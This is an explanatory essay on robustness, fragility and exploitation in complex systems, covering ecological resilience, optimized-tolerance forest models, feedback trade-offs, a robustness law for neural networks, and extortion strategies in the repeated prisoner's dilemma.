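# Fragility and robustness in complex systems: are simple, specialised systems easier to exploit than adaptive ones?

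## What robustness, specialisation and exploitation mean

Robustness is the ability of a system to maintain a stated function under a stated set of disturbances. The system may be a cell, a fishery, a bank, a computer network or a trained AI model, and ecologists, engineers, biologists and computer scientists have all studied why some systems keep working when conditions change while others fail. A common idea in these fields is that a specialised system, meaning one fitted closely to a narrow range of conditions, does very well inside that range and badly outside it, and that an opponent who learns where the range ends can repeatedly take advantage of this. Exploitation here means gaining repeatedly from a regular weakness in another system in a way that harms that system. Adaptive systems change their own behaviour or structure in response to what happens to them, and many people suppose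 that this makes them harder to exploit. Whether it does matters for the risks of AI, because an AI system can have such a weakness or take advantage of one in another system.

### Robustness and the words around it

Robustness always refers to a particular set of disturbances, or perturbations (Ay, 2020, *Ingredients for robustness*). One system can therefore be more robust than another to some disturbances and less robust to others. A modern airliner with electronic controls flies through weather that would have wrecked the Wright brothers' first aircraft. But a total loss of electric power could bring down the airliner, and it would not have affected the Wright brothers' controls, which ran on cables.

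Robustness depends just as much on which function is measured. The tardigrade, a microscopic animal, almost stops its metabolism when it dries out, and can revive years later when water returns. It is among the most robust animals known if the function is survival, but not if it is metabolism.

The tardigrade also shows why robustness differs from stability, the tendency to return to the same state after a disturbance. Jen's *Stable or robust* argues that robustness concerns the persistence of a system's features under kinds of disturbance that stability theory doesn't deal with. The ecologist Holling made a related distinction in 1973. According to Psych Safety's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, a summary of his paper, he called a system more stable the faster it returns to equilibrium and the less it fluctuates on the way.

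Two of Holling's cases show that steady numbers are poor evidence of robustness. The spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on fir trees in eastern Canada, is very rare for long periods and then breaks out and kills most of the mature fir. There had been six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. Despite these swings, the forest and the budworm both persist, because the outbreaks let spruce and birch survive alongside the fir and make room for young trees that feed later generations of budworm. In Lake Michigan, by contrast, the lake trout catch fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed. By the 1950s the trout were close to extinction. The immediate trigger was probably the sea lamprey, an invading predator, but Holling argues that decades of fishing had already reduced the population's capacity to absorb a shock, without obvious signs.

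Resilience is the recovery of function after a system has lost some or all of it. The word has other uses, which the systems engineer Woods (2015) sorted into four groups, including rebound after trauma, a synonym for robustness, and the opposite of brittleness. Holling meant something closer to persistence. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (National Academy of Engineering, 1996) connects the double meaning to a tension between efficiency and persistence, so the choice of definition can determine in advance whether a finely tuned system counts as resilient.

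A brittle system performs well within a range of conditions and fails abruptly just outside it. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, contrasts brittleness with the ability to stretch past the usual limit, as a hospital emergency department does when it reorganises its staff and priorities after a mass-casualty event. He also argues that most systems are more brittle than the people in charge realise, because workers lower down anticipate trouble and fill the gaps, which hides how close the system came to its limit.

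### Fragility as harm that outruns the shock

A fragile system loses much of its function under a specified disturbance, and the loss typically grows faster than the disturbance. Suppose the loss equals the square of the disturbance's size. Ten disturbances of size 1 then cause a total loss of 10, while one disturbance of size 10 causes a loss of 100. If the loss were proportional to the disturbance's size, the total loss would be the same in both cases.

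Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, write the general rule as

Π(nz) < n Π(z)

where z is the size of the small shock, n is any number above 1, and Π is the effect on the object, which is a negative number because it is a loss. In the example, −100 is less than −10. The rule covers shocks up to the level at which the object breaks.

They argue that long-lived objects respond in this way because small shocks are so common. The earth has close to 8,000 tremors below magnitude 2 every day, and if each did a proportional share of a great earthquake's damage, the houses would already have fallen down. This is persuasive for cups, houses and human bodies, but less so for a system that repairs itself between shocks or rarely meets small ones, because the harm from small shocks can't build up.

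A related test compares steady exposure with uneven exposure of the same average size. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, use the formula

F = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] / 2 − f(x)

where x is the average exposure, λ is how far each exposure departs from it, and f can be read as harm. Keep the squared harm from above and set both x and λ to 5. One exposure of 10 and one of 0 do an average of 50 units of harm, while two exposures of 5 do an average of 25, so F is 25. A positive F means that unevenness hurts. When λ is small, F is roughly λ²/2 times the second derivative of f, which measures how sharply the harm curve bends. An engineer can therefore estimate fragility by nudging a system up and down, without knowing how often large shocks occur.

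However, while small trials can detect a curve that is already bending, they will miss a sudden change outside the range they cover. Suppose a shelf carries any load up to 100 kilograms without damage and snaps above that. At a load of 50 kilograms, a change of 10 kilograms in either direction gives F = 0, and so does a change of 40.

Antifragility, a term coined by Taleb, is the opposite response, in which a system gains from variation. Taleb and West's main example is cancer treatment. If each increase in dose shrinks a tumour by more than the last, 140% of the standard dose followed by 60% will shrink it more than two standard doses, though the total is the same. Gershenson (2019), in *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of the immune system, which develops through exposure to a normal amount of infection. Taleb and West attach conditions that popular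 uses of the word tend to omit. Antifragility holds for one variable at a time and requires some limit on the worst losses. It also holds only over a limited range, so an immune system that benefits from colds may still succumb to a severe infection.

### Chance and adversaries

An adversary is an agent that chooses disturbances to cause failure. A system can handle random disturbances almost perfectly and still fail every time against an adversary.

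The difference shows up in how people measure robustness. *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* sets out a general measure that the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed:

R = ∫ ψ(p) ζ(p) dp

Here ζ(p) is how well the system performs under disturbance p, and ψ(p) is the probability of that disturbance. The measure sums performance over all disturbances, weighted by their probability, so it describes the average case. The worst case is the lowest value of ζ(p), however unlikely that disturbance is.

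A program might correctly handle all but one of a million possible inputs. If inputs are random and equally likely, it works 99.9999% of the time. If an adversary knows the bad input and is free to send it, they will send it every time, and the same program will always fail.

Real adversaries fall in between, because they have to find the bad input first. Someone who tries a thousand different inputs at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. The search can be much shorter if the adversary has a copy of the program to practise on, or if the program's outputs show when a guess is getting closer. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an adversary gets the failure it seeks, therefore means little unless we know how much effort and access the adversary had. Access depends on the attack surface, which is all the points where an adversary can influence the system.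 Once an adversary has found the weakness, using it again takes little effort until somebody repairs it.

An adversary can also do more harm to an ordinarily fragile system than chance does. If harm grows with the square of force, as described earlier, an adversary with 10 units of force will use them all in one strike, causing 100 units of harm, rather than in ten strikes of one unit each, causing 10 in total. In networks, the difference between an adversary and chance is in which parts are hit. Gershenson describes the Internet's pattern of links as robust to random failures but fragile to directed attacks.

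### Simple, specialised and non-adaptive systems

People often treat three properties as one when they call a system easy to exploit. A simple system has few parts or rules. A specialised system serves a narrow range of tasks or conditions, even if it has many parts or rules. A non-adaptive system does not change in response to what happens to it. Familiar examples combine these properties in different ways.

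| | Simple inside? | Specialised? | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-playing program | No | Yes | Answers each move, but typically learns nothing during a match |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Responds to temperature by a fixed rule |
| Rat | No | No | Yes, and it learns |

Gershenson defines adaptation as a change, made in response to the environment, that helps a system to fulfil its goals. By that definition, a thermostat adapts whenever it switches on the heating, but its rule never changes, so anyone who puts a warm lamp beside it can keep the room cold for as long as they like. *Regulation in ecological systems* describes a similar distinction in biology, between feedback that arises from the ordinary workings of an organism and regulation by a dedicated subsystem, which can switch the organism into a new way of operating. Much of the disagreement over whether adaptation protects a system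 arises because some people mean responding by a fixed rule and others mean changing the rule. An adversary can learn a fixed response and trigger it at will, whereas a system that revises its responses may at least prevent the same trick from working repeatedly.

The mixture also complicates comparisons. If a rat outlasts a thermostat, we cannot tell whether the rat's complexity, breadth or learning made the difference. A fair test has to vary one property and hold the others constant.

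### The four claims

The case that specialised systems are easier to exploit than adaptive ones rests on four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Tuning a system to a narrow range of conditions costs it robustness outside that range.
2. An adversary can find the resulting gap and use it.
3. Adaptation closes the gap.
4. Networks of many different parts resist simple exploitative strategies, which are short fixed rules that gain at others' cost, such as always cheating or always attacking the best-connected node.

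If narrow tuning makes systems worse in unfamiliar conditions, narrowly tuned systems should do worse there than broadly tuned ones with the same resources. A system that improved on its main task and lost nothing elsewhere would count against the claim. Complexity Explorer's *robustness* entry, in the Santa Fe Institute's online glossary, gives the usual reason to expect a trade-off, which is that a robust system has to run some of its parts below their best in some situations to work acceptably in most others. Kitano (2010), in *Violations of robustness trade-offs*, argues that the trade-off may hold only once a system is close enough to its optimum. The designer of a poorly designed machine can improve performance and robustness together until improving one further would reduce the other.

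If one attack works repeatedly, with resources the attacker can spare, it shows that adversaries can use the gap in that system. Even a thousand failed attacks are much weaker evidence that they can't, since the next attacker may search differently. A gap that adversaries know about but still cannot reach, or that takes more resources to reach than they would gain, would count against the claim.

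To show that adaptation closes gaps, a system that was beaten by an attack must later survive both that attack and variations on it, without opening a new weakness elsewhere. Engineers have long had doubts about that last condition. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation* notes that negative feedback in an electronic circuit can improve robustness for one range of inputs but introduce fragility elsewhere, and that no feedback protects completely against every disturbance.

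Woods adds three ways adaptive organisations break down. They can run out of capacity to respond when problems arrive too fast. Their departments can get in one another's way when each adapts sensibly to its own local goals. Or an organisation can keep using an outdated approach while evidence against it builds up, as he says happened before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Woods is writing about accidents, but an adversary could deliberately cause at least the first kind of breakdown by attacking faster than the organisation can adjust.

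The claim about networks would gain support if a fixed strategy that succeeded among identical members stopped succeeding once the members differed. It would lose support if the strategy spread through a varied network anyway, or if removing a few important members made the network fail. Gershenson gives an example in which variety lets a group do more tasks but makes it more vulnerable to failures. Ten agents can each do ten tasks. If the agents are all alike, the group can do only ten tasks, but it can still do all of them after nine agents fail. If no two agents share a task, the group can do a hundred tasks, but it loses ten of them whenever an agent fails.

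That example concerns agents that fail one at a time. The identical group fares much worse against an adversary because it is a monoculture, a population whose members are so alike that they all share one weakness. Whatever disables one agent can therefore disable the other nine. A third arrangement, which biologists call degeneracy, uses different kinds of agent that can do the same task. It keeps the spare capacity and avoids a single shared weakness, but makes the system harder to design and understand.

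### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem proves that a conclusion holds for every system that meets its assumptions, but not that a real fishery or neural network meets them. Simulations can handle rules too complicated for proof, and a researcher can change one rule at a time to see which ones matter, but the results show only what follows from the rules in the program. *Patterns of Stochastic Behavior in Dynamically Unstable High-Dimensional Biochemical Networks* defends simplified "toy" models on the ground that they are meant to describe only the core elements of a phenomenon, so leaving things out is not a flaw. That seems right, but it also limits what success with a toy model can show about the whole phenomenon.

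Controlled experiments are the best evidence of cause. *Robustness in biological and social systems (2012)* describes the basic design, in which researchers disturb one component, measure whether the function survives, and identify what the remaining parts contributed. These experiments are narrow in scope because the experimenter chooses the disturbances and usually works with systems small or short-lived enough for a laboratory.

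Field comparisons cover real systems over long periods, but those systems differ in many ways at once. Holling conceded that his selection of ecological examples was inevitably biased, that few cases had good long-term records, and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered fully. Selection bias is worse in case histories, because people write up disasters far more often than near misses. Case histories can trace how a failure unfolded and prove that it is possible, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. Woods partly avoids this problem by comparing cases in which people successfully stretched a system past its limits with cases in which their capacity to do so ran out.

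## Mathematical models of systems tuned to expected conditions

Mathematical models give the cleanest test of whether narrow tuning reduces robustness, because a researcher can state exactly which conditions a designer expects, work out the best design for them, and then change the conditions. Carlson and Doyle did this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* for systems that engineering or natural selection has shaped to give high output despite a known hazard. They explained their theory, which shares the paper's title and is often shortened to HOT, with a model of a forest that catches fire.

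### A forest planted for expected fires

The forest is a square grid, and each cell either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands somewhere on the grid. If it lands on an empty cell, nothing burns. If it lands on a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until the whole connected patch has gone. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land:

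Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

where ρ is the share of cells with trees before the fire and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that burns.

If a forester plants cells at random, extra trees raise the yield only up to a critical density of about 59% on a large grid. Above that density, most of the trees join into one enormous patch, so further planting mainly increases the number that burn, and the yield falls to zero when the grid is full.

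A few firebreaks make a large difference. In a grid of 32 by 32 cells where sparks are equally likely everywhere, leaving one row and one column empty near the middle divides the other 961 cells into four patches of 225 to 256 trees. A spark then burns about 226 trees on average, so the yield is about 72%.

The forester can do even better by learning where sparks tend to land. Carlson and Doyle made sparks common in one corner of their 32 by 32 grid and rare elsewhere. Their program started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, each in the cell that most increased the expected yield. Firebreaks ended up close together where sparks were common and far apart where they were rare. The yield passed 90%, even though the program tried only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts.

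The tuned forest has two weaknesses that a random forest lacks. One is its sensitivity to flaws in the firebreaks. In the four-patch example, a single tree in the gap between the largest patch and its neighbour joins them into a patch of 497 trees and reduces the yield from 72% to 60%. Changing one cell in a random forest barely affects the pattern of fires.

The tuned forest is also vulnerable to a change in where sparks land. Its largest patches are where sparks used to be rare. If sparks start to land evenly across the grid, these patches catch fire most often because they cover the most ground. Where sparks land makes no difference in a random forest, since every part of it is alike.

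At the same density, and with the pattern of sparks it was designed for, the tuned forest has much smaller fires on average than the random forest. Its performance drops sharply when conditions change, but from a high level. Whether it then does worse than the alternatives depends on how far conditions change, so its fragility alone does not show that the random forest is better.

Carlson and Doyle say that the model does not realistically represent any particular system and is at best remotely connected with forest management, but they think many real systems resemble it. Computer networks, for instance, cope well with the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to bugs in network software. A list of resemblances is weak evidence, because almost any large system is robust to something and fragile to something else. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*,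 tested the idea by varying the parameters of three mathematical models of the cell cycle, the process by which cells grow and divide. They report that fragile mechanisms in the models are targets of drugs in clinical cancer trials. If so, doctors are already looking for the fragile points of a highly evolved system in order to attack it, although the sensitivities come from models rather than living cells.

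### Dividing protection between two regions

*Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, by Manning, Carlson and Doyle, analyses a simpler version of the forest model that leaves out the map. In this version, a designer divides a fixed amount of protection among different kinds of event.

Suppose there are two regions. Each disturbance hits region A with probability 0.9 and region B with probability 0.1. The loss is 1 divided by the protection of the region hit, and total protection is 1. The designer wants to minimise

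0.9/a + 0.1/b, where a + b = 1

The solution makes protection proportional to the square root of probability. The square root of 0.9 is three times the square root of 0.1, so the best split is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The expected loss is then 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6, compared with 2.0 for an even split. (In the corresponding version of their model, Manning and colleagues subtract 1 from each loss, so that full protection means no loss. The best split is the same.)

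If the probabilities swap, so that B receives 90% of the hits, the tuned split loses 3.73 on average, while the even split still loses 2.0. An adversary who hits B every time raises the tuned split's loss slightly further, to 4.

A defender who adapts to changing conditions can still be exploited. If a defender always gives 0.75 to whichever region was hit last, the average loss is about 1.81 when hits are random, both before and after the probabilities swap. But an adversary who knows the rule hits the other region each time and causes a loss of 4 on every turn.

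| Defence | A hit 90% of the time | B hit 90% of the time | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B | 1.60 | 3.73 | 4.00 |
| Fixed, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B | 1.75 | 2.42 | 2.50 |
| Fixed, even split | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 for the region hit last | 1.81 | 1.81 | 4.00 |

Adapting by a predictable rule therefore works very well against a change in the odds but not at all against this adversary, who in effect steers the defender into twice the loss of a fixed even split. Some learning strategies lose repeated games in the same way. A defender who tosses a coin to decide which region gets 0.75 does better, with an average loss of 2.67 against an adversary who cannot see the result. This is still worse than the even split, because losses are so high when protection is low.

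The loss an adversary can cause grows as conditions become more predictable. If A receives 99% of the hits instead of 90%, the best split is about 0.91 and 0.09. The expected loss falls from 1.6 to 1.2, but an adversary can now cause a loss of about 11. A long run of good results under steady conditions may therefore mask increasing vulnerability to attack.

However, the severe fragility in these models comes from fully maximising average performance, and a design that gives up a little of that average is much less fragile. The 0.6 and 0.4 split in the table raises the expected loss by only 0.15 and cuts the worst loss from 4 to 2.5. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, reached the same conclusion for the forest, where an engineer who accepts a somewhat lower average yield can make disastrous fires rare.

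Adaptation can itself tune a system to expected conditions. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* applies a HOT-type model to the ageing immune system. Over a lifetime, memory cells tuned to past infections replace naive cells, which have not yet met an infection. The model immune system gets better at fighting common infections and worse at fighting rare ones, even though none of its parts wear out. The model shows only that specialisation could be enough to cause this weakness against rare infections, since deterioration may also contribute in a real body.

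### A forest with many owners

HOT assumes a single designer, or an evolutionary process that works like one, but power grids and the Internet have many owners, each looking after their own part. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divides a forest of 128 by 128 cells into equal square plots and varies the number of owners from 1 to 16,384. Each owner plants to maximise the expected number of surviving trees on their own plot, minus the cost of planting. In the simulation, owners repeatedly respond to one another until they approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no owner could gain by changing their own plot alone.

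The owners' interests conflict, because a tree that joins two patches also puts the neighbours' trees at risk. A simpler version, with trees in a line and lightning equally likely to strike any cell, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the line has 10,000 cells and planting a tree costs 0.9 of the value of a surviving tree. A single owner would leave a gap after about every 31 trees. If every cell has a different owner, each will plant as long as their own tree has at least a 90% chance of surviving, and the unbroken runs settle at between about 500 and 1,000 trees. In a run of 1,000, every tree has exactly a 90% chance of surviving, so the owners make no profit on average.

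On the square grid, a moderate number of owners was an advantage in one respect. When lightning was concentrated in one corner, a single owner put most of the firebreaks there, while 16 owners spread them almost evenly over the forest. Owners far from the corner built firebreaks to keep out fires from badly protected neighbours, and some neighbours built them together.

Vorobeychik and colleagues then moved the centre of the lightning to random places and recalculated the results for the existing forests. The move harmed forests with 16 to 1,024 owners much less than the forest with one owner. Those with up to roughly 256 owners had also done not much worse than the one-owner forest under the original lightning. The owners did not replant after the move, so the benefit came from having firebreaks in many places, not from adapting to the new conditions.

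Decentralisation also had drawbacks, as the largest fires grew with the number of owners. When planting was free, the total benefit was close to zero by 4,096 owners, each of whom held only four cells and rarely had reason to leave one empty. With one cell each, all owners adopt the simple, exploitative strategy of always planting, and a single spark can burn the entire forest.

In the model, dividing control protected the forest against a random shift in the hazard, provided that each owner held enough land to make firebreaks worthwhile. This finding is narrower than the claim that networks of many parts are robust. Vorobeychik and colleagues did not test an adversary who picks the worst cell. All the owners had the same goal and planned in the same way, so the results provide little evidence about whether differences among the parts help.

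### Feedback and the conservation of fragility

Unlike a forest layout, which stays fixed when a spark lands, feedback systems such as thermostats and aircraft controls respond to a disturbance while it is happening. An engineering theorem describes the limits of their response.

The theorem uses a quantity called the sensitivity function, S. At each frequency, it compares the effect of a disturbance with feedback to its effect without feedback. If the size of S is 0.1, feedback reduces the disturbance to a tenth, and if it is 2, feedback doubles it. Iglesias (2013), in *Systems Biology*, gives the result, known as Bode's integral, as

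∫₀^∞ log |S(ω)| dω ≥ 0

where ω is the frequency of the disturbance. The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback helps and positive where it makes things worse. Any improvement in one part of the range must therefore bring at least as much harm in another, measured on a logarithmic scale. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes the rest rise.

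The harm may be small at every frequency if the system can spread it over a wide range. Feedback that halves disturbances across a band 10 hertz wide could double them across another 10 hertz, or increase them by about 7% across 100 hertz. The trade-off becomes severe when the system can respond only over a limited range of frequencies, because the harm is then concentrated within that range.

The integral also rests on assumptions. The system has to be linear, meaning that twice the disturbance produces twice the response, or else stay close enough to its resting state for a linear approximation to work. It must be stable with the feedback in place. The usual proof also requires the strength of the feedback to fall off quickly enough at high frequencies. Without that condition, the trade-off can vanish. Suppose the feedback has strength 9/(1 + iω), which is what a single simple lag produces.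 Then

|S(ω)| = √[(1 + ω²) / (100 + ω²)]

which is below 1 at every frequency, so nothing gets worse anywhere. Real systems have further lags and delays, and these bring the trade-off back.

Biologists have found the same pattern in living systems. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* (Khammash, 2016) describes a model of a tissue in which stem cells either renew themselves or become mature cells. Feedback from the mature cells regulates how often each happens. This feedback keeps the number of mature cells nearly constant when their death rate changes slowly, but it amplifies the effect of changes at intermediate speed. Stronger feedback improves the response to slow changes but worsens the amplification.

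In experiments, researchers exposed yeast to salt-like stress that rose and fell at different rates, and found that one frequency severely inhibited growth. According to Khammash, they traced the weakness to a signalling network that is essential for coping with natural challenges, such as steadily rising stress. The weak point here is an adaptive response, and a fixed, repeated rhythm is enough to exploit it.

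Khammash calls the trade-off a conservation of robustness, but says that redesigning a system can change the total. In the model, the tissue resists disturbances much better overall if stem cells have a third option, such as becoming another type of cell. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, shows that a design can also lower the total. It was unstable without computer control, which limited how robust any controller could make it. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the normal safety margins, a task that would have been far easier with a conventional wing, and the aircraft flew only under a special exemption.

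Feedback can also shift fragility from one component to another. In the 1920s, telephone engineers struggled with amplifiers whose vacuum tubes varied unpredictably. The Bell Labs engineer Harold Black solved the problem by feeding part of the output back into the input with its sign reversed. In Khammash's modern example, the output of such an amplifier hardly depends on its internal gain, but a 1% change in either of two resistors changes the output by about 0.9%. This design works very well because precise resistors are easy to make and rarely change, but it is less attractive if an adversary can get at them.

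It is much less clear whether fragility is conserved outside linear feedback. Iglesias notes that the theorem holds much more generally than its usual form suggests. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, found a trade-off between robustness and performance in large networks, but again for linear dynamics. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation* tests whether making five nonlinear models of gene circuits less sensitive to one biochemical parameter makes them more sensitive to another. It did in two of the circuits, both with negative feedback, but not in the other three.

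Those three circuits are a counterexample to the idea that every gain in robustness is matched by an equal loss elsewhere. But the study covers how parameters affect the final steady state, whereas Bode's integral concerns disturbances that vary over time, so a circuit could avoid the trade-off in one case and still face it in the other. A circuit without the trade-off isn't necessarily robust, either. One of the three, in which a gene product increases its own production, always amplifies changes in the strength of that feedback. Conserved fragility is a theorem for a large class of linear systems, but for other systems it is best treated as a hypothesis to check.

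### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Bode's integral limits how well a system can respond. In 1956, the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a more basic limit, set by how many different responses the system has. Under his law of requisite variety, often summarised as "only variety can destroy variety", a system needs varied responses to counter varied disturbances.

Suppose that an attacker has six possible moves and a defender has two possible replies. Suppose also that, for any given reply, each of the six moves leads to a different outcome. Any one outcome can then come about in at most two ways, once with each reply. Six moves must therefore produce at least three different outcomes, however cleverly the defender chooses. In general,

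number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The defender needs at least six replies to guarantee the same good outcome every time. A specialised system with a few fixed responses cannot control the outcome once its environment, or an opponent, has many more moves than it does. The law also means that a defender needs only one or two good replies to defeat a simple exploitative strategy with one or two moves.

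The condition that different moves lead to different outcomes often fails. A thick wall stops hundreds of different projectiles without responding to any of them. Passive protection like this lets a simple system withstand many different disturbances, so the law does not show that robust systems must be complicated.

A system can also have enough responses and still fail to choose the right one in time. The defender who protects the region hit last has two responses for two possible attacks, which satisfies the law, but still loses 4 on every turn. If the defender had the same two responses but knew where the next attack would land, it could put all the protection there and the loss would be 1.

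Control theory has a related result about information, the internal model principle. Iglesias explains that a system can become completely and reliably insensitive to a class of disturbances only if it contains feedback and an internal process that can reproduce disturbances of that class. When the level of an attractive chemical rises, the bacterium *E. coli* changes how it swims for three or four seconds, then returns to its earlier behaviour even though the chemical is still there. It does this by accumulating its past errors, which a system must do to cancel a constant change. Other kinds of disturbance require other kinds of feedback. Perfect adaptation is thus a form of specialisation, since it works for the class of changes that the system can reproduce internally.

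### Fitting data smoothly

The mathematical models so far describe systems tuned to a hazard, whereas a trained AI model is tuned to a set of examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that small AI models cannot fit noisy examples closely without becoming unstable for some inputs.

One measure of stability is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in input that caused it. A model with a low constant is smooth, meaning that small changes to the input have only small effects. A high constant means that at least one small change has a large effect, and an adversary looks for such changes.

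Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of values that describe each example, and p the number of adjustable parameters in the model. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the theorem states that

Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels, and ε is how far the model's squared error on the training examples falls below σ². If ε is above zero, the model has started to memorise the noise.

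A standard collection of handwritten digits, for example, has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. A model needs about 60,000 parameters to fit the labels at all, and at that size the square-root term is 28. Reducing this term to 1 takes 60,000 × 784 parameters, or about 47 million. Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes d times as many parameters as only fitting them.

The proof starts with one smooth function chosen before any data is collected. When the input dimension d is large, a smooth function gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match labels that vary at random. Its chance of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²), where L is its Lipschitz constant. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so for one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the bound.

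The result assumes that the labels contain noise, the parameters are not enormous, and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions are nearly constant over most of the data. Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks can break the law if their parameters have no size limit. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that this limit is largely unnecessary for a common family of two-layer networks, though with a slightly weaker bound.

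The isoperimetry assumption matters more, because nobody knows how well real images or text satisfy it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) weakens the assumption and extends the law to examples that depend on one another, such as successive states of a changing system. But Wu, Huang and Zhang found that for data in general, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for smooth fitting (*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, 2022). The extra factor of d therefore comes from how the data are distributed and is not a universal requirement for robustness.

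Bubeck and Sellke roughly estimated that robust models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They called this discussion "highly speculative", mainly because the answer depends on how many dimensions the images effectively have. Only experiments on models of different sizes can show how much scale helps in practice.

Even where the law holds, having enough parameters makes a smooth fit possible but does not guarantee one. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the final layer. In the settings they studied, these models stayed fragile however large they became. A smooth fit can also be inaccurate on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke's own example of a smooth fit is close to a lookup table. It stores every training example and gives the right label at each one, but its output fades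 to zero in between.

A small model can also avoid the problem by fitting the data less closely. The bound applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, so stopping training when the error reaches that level removes the need for extra parameters. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments that support early stopping for this purpose. As with the forest and the two regions, much of the fragility comes from maximising performance on the expected cases, and a simple system that accepts lower performance on those cases may avoid it.

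## Repeated games and who can exploit whom

In the model with two regions to protect, a defender who always guarded the most recently attacked region lost every turn to an adversary who knew the rule. Game theorists study more generally what one player can gain from another who follows a fixed rule, learns from experience or reasons about the opponent. Their results favour the adaptive player less than one might expect.

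### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

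When the same players meet many times, each can respond to what the other did before. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Always defecting earns 5 points a round from someone who always cooperates, but only about 1 point a round from a tit-for-tat player, who stops cooperating after the first round.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some simple strategies can force an opponent to accept an unfair share while remembering only one round. Earlier results had encouraged the assumption that no simple strategy could do this.

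### How extortion works

Suppose an extortioner wants her surplus to be three times her victim's, where a player's surplus is what they earn above the 1 point each gets when both defect. Press and Dyson call the number three her extortion factor. After each round, she subtracts three times the victim's surplus in that round from her own and divides the result by 26. If she cooperated in that round, she then adds 1. The result is the probability that she cooperates in the next round.

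| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, victim) | Her surplus minus 3 × his | Probability that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies because their proof makes the determinant of a matrix equal zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, gave a simpler proof, which follows how likely the extortioner is to cooperate from one round to the next. That probability stays between 0 and 1, so over a long game its rises and falls must average out to almost zero. But her strategy makes the expected change equal to 1/26 of the difference in the table's third column.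 The difference must therefore average out to zero as well, which means that

s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1)

where s_X is the extortioner's average payoff and s_Y is the victim's. The argument holds whatever the victim does. Dividing by any number from 13 upwards would enforce the same relation.

The victim does best by always cooperating. Both players then cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11, and only the extortioner defects in the other 4. She averages about 3.73 points a round and he averages about 1.91, whereas two cooperators would get 3 each. Raising her extortion factor could bring her average up towards 4.33, but the victim's best payoff would fall towards 1, and he would lose any reason to cooperate.

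### The victim who adapts and the victim who refuses

Press and Dyson next considered a victim who adapts by making small changes to his strategy that raise his own payoff. In every simulation they ran with an extortion factor of 5, the victim ended up earning what he would by always cooperating, 1.59 points a round, while the extortioner earned 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens, but they did prove that the victim cannot escape the fixed relation between their payoffs by changing his strategy quickly, even on every move, or by remembering more rounds.

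This result weighs against the claim that adaptation closes gaps. The extortioner plays by four fixed probabilities and never learns, and she profits because her victim learns. A victim who always defected and could not learn would have held her to 1 point a round.

At an extortion factor of 3, the victim gets 0.91 points a round more than under mutual defection but 1.09 fewer than under mutual cooperation. He has learned correctly, because cooperating is the best reply to an opponent who will never change.

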